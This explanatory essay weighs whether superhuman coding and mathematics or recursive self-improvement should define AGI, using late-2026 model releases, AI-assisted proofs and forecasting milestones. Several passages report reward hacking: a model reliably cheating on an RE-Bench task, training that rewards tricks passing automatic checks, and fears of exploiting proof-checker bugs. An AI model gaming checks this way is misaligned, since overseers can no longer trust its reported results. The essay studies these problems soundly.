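# Should Self-Improvement and Superhuman Coding Define AGI or Superintelligence?

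## What AGI and ASI mean, and what a criterion is for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds the best humans in all or nearly all intellectual work. Researchers, companies and governments use both terms, but they disagree about which tasks count, which humans to compare AI with, and how to tell when AI has reached either threshold. Some set the threshold at the point where AI surpasses humans at coding and mathematics and begins to improve itself. Others would set it by the breadth of a system's abilities, or by AI's effects on work and society.

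The disagreement intensified in September 2026. On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can work directly inside ordinary software. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He ended the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Three days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived."

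Neither man named a test that Astra had passed. Brockman relied on OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), but that phrase doesn't specify which humans, or smarter at what. At the briefing he also described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a trade publication quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Huang had already announced AGI once that year, as *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reported in March. TechSpot reports that he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw that time, so his grounds had changed by the second announcement. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, replied that Huang had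 offered "no evidence and no definitions".

Nvidia sold the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, and it had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. As The Next Web notes, this doesn't make Huang wrong. But as long as AGI has no fixed meaning, whoever announces it also gets to choose what it means, and in this case the announcers had a lot of money at stake.

### Astra against the proposed tests

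A week after the release, the AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, tried to supply the missing test. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra's public results with the tests researchers have proposed over the decades. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. Astra did less well on OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a model operates a computer (72.6%), on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 (57.9%), and on the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam (57.2% with tools).

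The most telling result came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based puzzle worlds without instructions, where the player has to explore, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, which carries forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% when OpenAI's own tools also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines.

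ARC Prize still declined to call Astra an AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its puzzle worlds have fixed rules and goals, which the real world mostly lacks.

The AGI Society raises the further difficulty of deciding which system is being judged. Within days of the release, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, an internal model stronger than Astra produced the proposed proof, and Astra helped to formalise and verify it. The proof was still under independent scrutiny when the society wrote. A result that two systems produce together does not show that either could produce it alone, so a claim about "AGI" has to specify whether it concerns a model, a model with its tools, or all the systems a company is running.

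The society concluded that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI", and its list of candidates helps to explain why. Alan Turing's imitation game measures whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Nils Nilsson's employment test measures what share of human jobs machines can do acceptably. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks, and would take success at eight as strong evidence of generality. These proposals measure different things because their inventors had different things in mind, and no score can settle which of those things should be called AGI.

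### Where the terms came from

The ambition to build AGI is much older than the phrase "artificial general intelligence". jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)* recounts that Turing spoke in 1947 of machines that could do any job a human computer could do, and that the Dartmouth research project John McCarthy launched in 1955 had self-improvement on its agenda. The phrase caught on in the early 2000s, when the researcher Ben Goertzel was looking for a book title to replace "Real AI", which he knew would annoy people. His former employee Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel adds in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he later learned Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the phrase before him.

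The word "general" distinguished AGI from the AI of the time, which was narrow. One program recognised zip codes, another detected credit card fraud, and another filtered spam. Nobody needed a precise definition, because every existing system was plainly not general. Goertzel's early account was nevertheless demanding. An AGI would understand and control itself to a reasonable degree, solve varied problems in varied contexts, and learn to solve problems that were unknown when its makers built it.

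Later definitions dropped much of this. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes how the definition narrowed from any task a human can do, including fixing a car, to tasks a human can do at a computer, and then to only the economically valuable ones among those. jasmi.news describes the same shift toward what is measurable and achievable, and includes recursive self-improvement among the ideas that became less prominent. People who now want to define AGI by self-improvement are therefore reviving an old theme of the field.

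ASI has a simpler history. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "superintelligence" for machines that greatly exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, and saw human-level AI as a stage on the way there. Goertzel and his colleagues expected the same progression. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel tells Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. More recently, people have blurred the two ideas in ordinary talk, and many now use "AGI" to mean something far above human ability.

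### Generality and level

Generality is how many kinds of task a system can do, and level is how well it does them. A system can have a lot of one and very little of the other. Musser's examples are a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but completely narrow, and the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text), which people could ask almost any question even though the models were barely articulate.

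Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, defines AGI by generality alone. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that AGI was already here because language models did things nobody had directly trained them to do. This position is consistent, but it dates AGI to a time when the systems still did most things badly and nearly everything people had hoped for or feared from AGI had yet to happen.

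Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, has a different objection. He thinks a truly intelligent system shouldn't need the whole internet to learn. Neither generality nor level of ability captures this requirement, because it concerns how a system acquires its abilities. ARC Prize's definition reflects the same concern by referring to learning as efficiently as a human.

Under the definition given at the start, ASI requires both performance far above the best humans and nearly complete breadth. Making a calculator faster does not bring it closer to superintelligence, because it still lacks breadth. The interesting cases are systems between the calculator and the chatbot that far surpass every human in a few very important fields, with coding and mathematics the obvious candidates.

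### Criterion, indicator and cause

Proposed criteria for AGI or ASI fall into four main kinds. A coding and mathematics criterion is met when AI outperforms the best people in those fields. A self-improvement criterion is met when AI improves AI, and the improved AI is better at making the next improvement. A breadth criterion is met when a system matches people across most or all kinds of intellectual work. An impact criterion is met when AI causes a large change in jobs, growth or society, regardless of its test results.

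Most definitions fit somewhere in this scheme. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight. Four concern breadth and differ mainly in the standard of comparison: doing most economically valuable work, doing most professions as well as a typical person, beating the top experts at virtually every cognitive task, or matching the mental abilities of a well-educated adult. One is the automation of nearly all AI research, with the acceleration that would follow. Another is "transformative AI", AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The remaining two, automated science and the independent pursuit of goals, fit the scheme less neatly. None of the eight is a threshold in coding and mathematics alone, which suggests that people who stress those fields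 usually care about them for the sake of something else.

The sentence "AGI arrives when AI surpasses us at coding and begins to improve itself" can mean that these developments are the criterion for AGI, an indicator of it, or a cause of it. In medicine, the criterion for infection is a microbe multiplying in the body. Fever is an indicator, or evidence, of infection, and dirty drinking water may be the cause. A doctor who confuses these will misdiagnose some patients, because heatstroke also raises the temperature, some infections produce no fever, and many people drink dirty water and stay well.

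If superhuman mathematics is a criterion for AGI, then a system that outdoes every mathematician is an AGI, even if it cannot run a small shop. If it is an indicator, the achievement is evidence of general ability, and the strength of that evidence depends on whether skill in mathematics tends to come with other skills. It does to some extent in people, but this has to be shown for machines. If it is a cause, the achievement matters because such a system could help build an AGI, which would not yet exist. The same three readings apply to a self-improvement loop. An argument for one reading may not support the others, and much of the debate uses evidence for the causal reading to defend a definition.

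Benchmarks are indicators, and they often work in only one direction. Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* reports a remark that Lukas Donkers, the first game developer to join the ARC-AGI-3 project, made before Astra. He said that a machine's success on the test would not mean AGI had arrived, but that as long as the test remained unsolved, one could be very confident it had not. By that reasoning, Astra's 99.9% removes one reason for denying that it is an AGI but does not prove that it is one. Whether the score removes even that reason is debatable, because ARC Prize holds that a future AGI should be able to solve the puzzles in the standard setup, where Astra scored 62.7%.

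### What a criterion has to do

People want a criterion for AGI so that they can write a law, trigger a safety measure, plan a career, or settle a bet. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a review of the field's terminology, notes that the choice of definition can affect whether a legal rule is enforceable. Four requirements follow fairly directly from these uses.

A criterion should be observable, preferably by someone other than the company making the claim. This is difficult because a new capability will probably exist first inside the laboratory that developed it. Sarma and colleagues also doubt that controlled tests can always show whether a system has the broad, real-world abilities that cause the most concern.

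A criterion should also give a result while there is still time to act on it. The forum post *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* argues that one popular milestone, machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, comes too late because the events that deserved attention will already have happened. Criteria based on impact are especially likely to have this problem. When American factories electrified, the productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. AI may well spread faster than that, and how early a result is needed depends on its purpose. A government planning for unemployment can watch the labour market, but one worried about cyberattacks cannot wait for the damage to show up in statistics.

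Developers can also game a criterion. Sarma and colleagues discuss defining AGI by its inputs, such as the computing power used in training. Inputs are comparatively easy to observe, but the same amount of computing power can produce very different abilities, and a developer who wants to avoid a rule can stop just short of the threshold. Test scores have a related weakness, because a published test becomes a target. Earlier in 2026, two leading models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Astra's much higher score looks mostly like real progress, especially given how few moves it needed. However, some outside evaluators attribute its record scores to heavy prompt optimisation, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

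The last requirement is that a criterion pick out something that matters. Defining AGI as a perfect score on a particular exam would make the criterion observable and prompt, but reaching that score would matter little. The economist's measure, a transformed economy, matters a great deal but comes late. No proposal so far meets all four requirements well, so choosing among the proposals partly means deciding which weakness to accept.

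### Why the definitions came apart

The choice of definition matters more than it long seemed to, because AI abilities are jagged, far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. A jagged system has no single level to compare with "the human level", so whether it qualifies depends on which tasks a definition includes and how much weight each one gets. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner writes that if machines had climbed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, they might have satisfied all the competing definitions at roughly the same time.

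Astra, for example, easily qualifies as AGI if open-ended competence with language is enough. It also meets a threshold in mathematics, or comes very close. If the standard is reliable performance across everything a skilled person does at a computer, its scores on computer use and command-line work leave room for doubt. All three judgments can be correct at once. Todd argues in *Do we already have AGI?* that calling an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, an AGI usefully stresses how general it is, but also misleads, because most people who use the term mean something more capable than skilled humans at most cognitive tasks.

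The effect on forecasts is large. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for the "full automation of labor." The RAND review explains the gap by separating three stages that people often conflate: a capability exists, then firms deploy it, then society changes. The wording of the questions probably contributes too, since different framings of the same definition moved the answers by ten to fifteen years.

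In policy exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had. Agreeing on a definition would not have removed every difference. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

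## Superhuman coding and mathematics as a threshold

"Better than people at coding and mathematics" is an imprecise threshold. An AI might beat the average programmer or the best one, at a tenth of the cost or a hundred times the cost, alone or with an engineer fixing its mistakes. For someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the expected wait, according to the forecasting blog Planned Obsolescence. Forecasters have therefore defined the coding half in some detail. Mathematics has no comparable definition in common use, and people usually point to famous open problems instead.

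### The superhuman coder and the automated coder

The best-known definition of a superhuman coder accompanied AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) call an AI a superhuman coder if the company that owns it could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies as it has human research engineers, with each copy finishing coding tasks on average 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The copies must also handle tasks from any human researcher's area of expertise.

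A company with 200 research engineers would therefore need to run 6,000 copies. A job that takes its best engineer 30 days would take a copy one day, so together the copies would do as much coding as 180,000 such engineers. The company's research would speed up by much less, since experiments also need computing power and somebody has to choose them. The definition covers writing the code for an experiment but not deciding which experiments are worth running, a skill the forecasters call research taste. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first superhuman coder to have at least as much research taste as the median researcher at a leading company, but they didn't require this.

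In December 2025 the same forecasting group, AI Futures Project, adopted an easier milestone, the automated coder. *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes it as an AI that can replace a project's entire coding staff. According to a footnote, an AI qualifies if a present-day AI company could remove all its human coders, let the AI use 5% of its computing power, and still progress as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. In a 2026 update, AI Futures Project says the milestone is reached when the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than give up AI for coding.

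| | Superhuman coder | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparison | The company's best engineer | The whole coding staff, working without AI |
| Tasks | Coding for AI research, in every researcher's speciality | All of the project's coding |
| Speed | 30 times the best engineer's, on average | No figure per copy; total output must match the staff's |
| Number of copies | 30 for every human research engineer | No figure |
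| Share of computing power | 5% | 5% |
| Choosing experiments | Not required | Not required |

Both definitions sensibly compare AI with specialists. Todd points out that beating randomly selected people isn't very interesting, because employers don't hire at random. But the superhuman coder's speed is an average, so a copy could be hundreds of times as fast as the best engineer on routine work and slower on the hardest problems. The automated coder could make up for mediocre copies by having many of them, but it would still have to finish the hardest tasks without help from human coders.

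Both definitions tie the cost limit to the company's own budget, so a company can get closer to the threshold without improving its AI. If it doubles its supply of chips, each copy of the AI can use twice as much computing power and still fit within the 5%. If it lays off half its research engineers, it needs only half as many copies to meet the definition of a superhuman coder.

The definitions also set few limits on supervision. An automated coder works without human coders, but the researchers remain and may spend any amount of time writing instructions and checking results. The project must keep its pace, which limits this somewhat because supervision leaves the researchers less time for research.

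### Why coding and mathematics

AI models are software, and people train and run them with more software. An AI that writes excellent code can therefore help build its successor far more than one that writes excellent poetry. Designing AI algorithms also takes mathematics, so mathematical skill helps too, though less than coding skill does.

The two fields also share the practical advantage that many of their tasks are verifiable, meaning that the result can be checked quickly and accurately, often by a computer. A computer can run a program against a set of tests, or check a proof line by line if it is written in a formal language such as Lean.

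Verifiability lets developers train a model by trial and reward, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They start with a language model already trained on a large body of text and collect problems whose solutions can be checked automatically. The model attempts each problem several times, with some randomness so the attempts differ. The checker gives each attempt a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

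In one common version, the training program then subtracts the average reward for that problem from each attempt's reward. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success scores +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The program adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failures less likely. The altered model then tries more problems, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times.

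If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves. They don't need a person who can solve these problems, because the checker only has to recognise a right answer, which is often far easier than finding one. This is why the method can take a model beyond the ability of the people who train it.

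The weakness of automatic checks is that training rewards whatever passes them, including tricks. Lifland and Jurkovic based part of their forecast on RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks, and had to drop one task because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, reliably cheated at it. Proof checkers are much stricter, but they can have bugs too. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, writes in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that there was a short spike in bugs found in Lean's own checker and others. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an AI try this without being told to, but he built a new checker and formally proved that it cannot accept a false proof.

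Ordinary software tests provide no such guarantee. A proof checker verifies every step of an argument, whereas a test suite tries a limited number of inputs and usually does not measure whether another engineer could understand the code next year.

### Mathematics in late 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis concerns how closely the count of prime numbers follows its expected pattern, and it had gone unproved for more than 150 years. The proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read.

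Volunteers checked the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the library compiles, that the theorem it proves is exactly the standard formal statement of the hypothesis, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT replayed all 175,187 of the library's modules through Lean's core checker with no rejections (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Human experts in Lean and number theory still had to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, since a checker can only establish that a proof matches its statement.

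Alpöge posed the question and also helped guide the work. In a note quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says he had been trying to combine two very different ideas that appeared together in a simplified setting, and that he guided the work to the right analogous setting for the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Among dozens of surprising steps, he singles out the length Claude chose for a certain chain of mathematical transformations, which he expected to astonish other number theorists.

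So the proof shows what an expert and an AI can do together, with the AI supplying much of the invention. An earlier attempt in 2026 suggests that success required more than asking an AI to solve the problem. Anthropic reports that Claude could not resolve the hypothesis in that attempt but produced a new partial result as a by-product. Claude offered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then worked out how the result related to earlier research.

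The next famous problem was solved on December 2, apparently with less human help. The invariant subspace problem concerns operators, which are rules that transform the points of a space. It asks whether every bounded operator on a separable complex Hilbert space, a standard kind of infinite-dimensional space, must map some smaller closed subspace into itself, other than the one containing only zero. The answer is no. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that the paper and its formal version are credited to an internal Claude model, while Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the work and improved its presentation. Three checkers accepted the formal proof. The audit also established that the proof concerns Hilbert spaces, not the broader class of Banach spaces, for which mathematicians already had counterexamples.

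These two results are better evidence than a long list of lesser ones would be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, argues in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign decades in advance, so a sceptic can't say that AI just picked a problem that happened to suit it. A sceptic could say that about earlier results, because few people had singled out those problems. As recently as July, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a solution to the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and their later forecast was still around 2035.

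Yudkowsky also expects the methods to extend to "anything you can definitely test", which would include making better AI. Even if this prediction is right, much valuable work has no definite test. But in the narrower task of proving theorems that people have already stated, AI has now proved some that the best mathematicians tried and failed to prove. How much guidance it needs seems to vary by problem.

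### Coding in 2026

Coding has no single result comparable to the Riemann hypothesis, so forecasters rely on indirect measures. The best known is the time horizon, which METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, introduced in 2025. An AI's 80% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the AI completes 80% of the time. In April 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic used a figure of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and expected time horizons to double about every four and a half months. By early 2026 Todd judged that AI was at expert level on coding tasks several hours long, but still worse than almost everyone at managing anything that takes more than a couple of days.

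Nobody knows which time horizon would mark the threshold. Lifland's median estimate of the horizon needed for a superhuman coder was 10 years, on tasks like METR's, while Jurkovic's was six weeks. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less progress than the one before. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that this assumption alone could move AI Futures Project's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. AI Futures Project now doubts whether any finite time horizon corresponds to the milestone.

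AI Futures Project has therefore shifted most of its weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Estimates of it also vary widely. A METR study found a factor between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR considered this too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees put it at about 4 in an internal survey in April 2026, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. The forecasters think the employees probably overestimate it, and the earlier survey drew on especially heavy users. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, settled on an estimate of 2.

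The forecast date for an automated coder depends heavily on the starting uplift. Kokotajlo assumes that the gain from AI, meaning the uplift minus one, doubles every five months, and that an automated coder will arrive when the uplift reaches about 20. If the uplift starts at 2, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months. Starting from METR's lowest figure gives 44 months, and starting from the Anthropic survey's figure gives 13.

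AI could speed up engineers twentyfold before it can replace them, because a mixed team can give AI everything it does well and keep people for the rest. Without people, the tasks that AI does badly hold up the whole project. The automated coder's threshold therefore depends heavily on AI's weakest coding skills, which are hard to infer from its average performance.

None of these measurements shows that AI has met either definition. In the 2026 update, one of AI Futures Project's forecasters gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, assuming AI develops as fast as technically feasible. AI's share of the work inside the laboratories is a separate matter, since a company can give AI most of its coding and still depend on its engineers for the rest.

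### Hard cases for the threshold

An AI could prove famous theorems but be unable to maintain a large codebase, so anyone who uses "coding and mathematics" as a threshold has to decide whether one is enough. GPT-6 Astra is a similar case. It had a near-perfect FrontierMath score but did much less well on command-line tasks, and the OpenAI figures that the AGI Society collected also include 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and only 41.4% on AutomationBench. Percentages from different tests aren't directly comparable, because each test's makers choose its difficulty. Still, the scores give no reason to assume that a model that has mastered research mathematics has also mastered practical work on a computer.

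Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast helps explain why superhuman coding and superhuman mathematics might arrive at different times. Their milestones begin with month-long software projects that change up to 10,000 lines of code, with clear instructions and tests. Later milestones involve codebases of more than 500,000 lines, and then the same work with no tests and only a vague description of what the result should do. In relative terms, the forecasters disagreed most about how hard it would be to work without tests. Jurkovic's median was three months of progress at the 2024 pace, Lifland's was six, and professional forecasters from FutureSearch estimated 18. A theorem prover doesn't have this difficulty, because a formal statement specifies exactly what counts as success.

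An AI that matched the best engineer in every respect but cost a hundred times as much would have top human ability. It would still be far from a superhuman coder, which Lifland and Jurkovic require to be 30 times faster and 30 times cheaper than the best people, so its costs would have to fall by a factor of 3,000. It would probably also fail as an automated coder unless the company had an enormous computing budget.

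A definition based on ability alone would give an earlier warning, but one that includes cost would better predict when the work changes, so the choice depends on what the definition is for. A company needs code every day, so an AI that cost a hundred times an engineer's salary would change little about how the company works. But mathematicians need only one proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and many institutions would pay a hundred times a mathematician's salary for it. Price also tends to fall. Lifland expected it to take about seven months to get from an AI that matches human engineers in cost and speed to one that is 30 times cheaper and 30 times faster, though his 80% range ran from one month to four years.

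Chess engines are the most awkward case for this threshold. They are far better than any human player, and chess is thoroughly verifiable because the rules settle who has won, yet hardly anyone considers them candidates for AGI. Todd uses Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, as his example of a strong but narrow AI. Superhuman performance at a verifiable task is therefore not enough, and supporters of a coding and mathematics threshold have to explain what these fields have that chess lacks.

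One argument for using coding as a threshold is that it draws on broad knowledge. Programmers write software for banks, hospitals and laboratories, and doing so well requires some understanding of each. The argument is reasonable, but it supports coding as an indicator of general ability rather than a definition of it, and its strength depends on whether the skills transfer to other tasks. It also fits the superhuman coder poorly, because that definition covers only the coding involved in AI research.

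The other answer is that coding, unlike chess, can help produce better AI. That makes coding important as a cause of AI progress, but it doesn't make a superb coder an AGI, any more than a superb chip factory would be one. The people who devised these milestones seem to agree. AI Futures Project has largely stopped using the term "AGI" in its own work, and it places the automated coder well before an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Todd likewise calls automated coding a waypoint.

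### The Fields medallists' objection

Some mathematicians doubt that solved problems are the right measure even within mathematics. On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the field's highest honours, published a declaration against how AI companies use mathematical problems as a benchmark. Terence Tao, one of the signatories, posted the text as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). The signatories accept that AI can solve major open problems. They object that a solution is only a "tool and proxy" for understanding, which is mathematicians' actual goal.

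Solving a famous problem used to signal progress in mathematics, because whoever solved it had almost certainly found new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until a student could learn them from a textbook. The signatories fear that if AI companies produce solutions faster than people can absorb them, people will accumulate true statements without gaining understanding. They also complain that rushed announcements leave no time to credit earlier work.

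The declaration is about the health of mathematics and doesn't propose a definition of AGI, but it bears on the threshold. When only people solved problems, a solution was good evidence of understanding. It may be weaker evidence when a machine reached the solution in another way. For example, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers and his group in Cambridge tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how people do it. Language models now prove such theorems without the group's insights.

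Gowers nevertheless declined to sign. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026), he agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but denies that understanding is everyone's primary goal. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, others do the reverse, and many fall in between. If he is right, a solved problem is more than a proxy for understanding, at least for some mathematicians.

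Two further replies appeared in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that standards of understanding have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Researchers also routinely rely on theorems they haven't digested. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results, but notes that universities have long rewarded producing papers. He also questions whether AI could become extremely good at proving theorems without coming to understand them.

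Doğan's last point matters most for defining AGI, because a proof that no person understands may still have required understanding from the AI that found it. Alpöge's account gives this view some support. He describes Claude contributing specific ideas that an expert could recognise as surprising and right, which is hard to explain as the result of a blind search through millions of possible steps. But it is one collaborator's description of one project. Nguyen's examples are weaker support, since they show that mathematicians can use results they don't understand, which the signatories never denied.

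A better test would be whether an AI can find the few ideas that matter in a proof, shorten the argument, and explain it so that others can use it, as mathematicians do after a theorem is proved. The Lean and Mathlib communities were still looking forward to that work when they certified the Riemann proof. Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof massively, perhaps very soon. But proof checkers cannot test whether an explanation is illuminating, so developers cannot train a model to write illuminating explanations the way they train it to prove theorems.

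## What counts as a self-improvement loop

Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is the usual name for the process in which AI's skill at coding and mathematics helps produce better AI. People who use the term disagree about how much of the work AI has to do and whether progress has to speed up. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the terms "aligned RSI" and "rapid RSI" without spelling out the abbreviation. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) remarked, "I think it's their new AGI." If he is right, defining AGI by self-improvement would replace one vague term with another.

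### Four meanings of self-improvement

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates four ideas that are often called recursive self-improvement. The broadest is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs later become its inputs. Engineers design new computers on existing ones, so computing has had such a loop for decades, and AI has also had one for a long time. Recursive self-improvement in the ordinary sense is a feedback loop in which each AI helps more with building its successor than the previous AI did. The increase can be any size, so a model that saves its developers an hour on the next model would qualify if the next one saved them 61 minutes.

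The second idea is R&D automatability. AI research is automatable when AI can, on its own, make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. Research can meet this definition even if a company keeps its human researchers, for example because regulators require it or because organisations change slowly.

Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that speeds up even when human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. It is hard to observe because AI companies keep hiring people and buying chips. If progress speeds up in a year when a company triples its computing power, the extra chips may explain the entire speedup.

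Strictly, an intelligence explosion means AI capabilities go to infinity in a finite time. No real capability can do that, so this definition describes the behaviour of an equation. Many people use the phrase more loosely to mean any very fast acceleration.

Automation and acceleration can each occur without the other. If AI could do all AI research exactly as well and as cheaply as people, a company that replaced its staff with AI at the same total cost would progress at the same pace as before. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an intelligence explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, although I. J. Good assumed in 1965 that it would follow once a machine could design better machines. Acceleration could also begin while people still do, say, a tenth of the research, if each improvement in AI makes the rest so much more productive that the whole effort speeds up, at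 least for a time.

### Anthropic's stricter definition

In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* applied the term "recursive self-improvement" to AI "contributing to speeding up" AI research, and reported that Anthropic was already seeing signs of it. A month later, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserved the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. "We are not there yet," they wrote. Both statements were true because they used different definitions of the term.

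Anthropic's definition is closest to automatability, but it covers the whole job, including choosing what to work on, and has no cost limit. An AI that needed ten times a human team's budget to build a slightly better successor would satisfy it.

| Meaning | What has to be true | Must AI be able to do all the research? | Must progress speed up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | AI helps to improve AI | No | No |
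| R&D automatability | AI could match human researchers' improvements, at equal cost | Yes | No |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Progress speeds up with outside inputs fixed | No | Yes |
| Intelligence explosion | Capability goes to infinity in finite time | No | Yes, without limit |
| Anthropic's usage | AI can build its successor without people | Yes | No |

Forecasts that seem to conflict may be about different rows in this table. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) an 8% chance, that growth in effective compute would triple in speed by 2029. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. In May 2026, Clark gave about a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. That could happen without a threefold acceleration, so we can't tell from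 these numbers alone whether Clark is more optimistic than METR's experts, though he may well be.

Favaro and Clark, writing for Anthropic, describe three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls, perhaps because judgement doesn't improve with scale or because chips and electricity run short, but today's AI abilities still spread through the economy. They include this future for completeness and consider it unlikely. In the second, AI does most of the work of AI development and efficiency gains compound, while people continue to set research directions and judge results. Favaro and Clark think the evidence points to this future. AI builds its own successors only in the third, where people move mostly to oversight and verification.

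These futures differ mainly in what people still do, so which one occurs doesn't determine whether progress accelerates. Self-sustaining acceleration could begin in the second future, while people still set the direction, and it might not occur even in the third. Favaro and Clark expect the pace in the third to depend on the supply of computing power, or on how fast AI finds more efficient ways to use it. If the supply is fixed and efficiencies get harder to find, progress in a fully automated laboratory will slow down.

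### When a loop accelerates

Cunningham and colleagues use algorithmic efficiency to work out when a self-improvement loop speeds up. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level, so halving the computing power doubles the efficiency. Efficiency rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026 by one simple measure, the computing power needed to match the training performance of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

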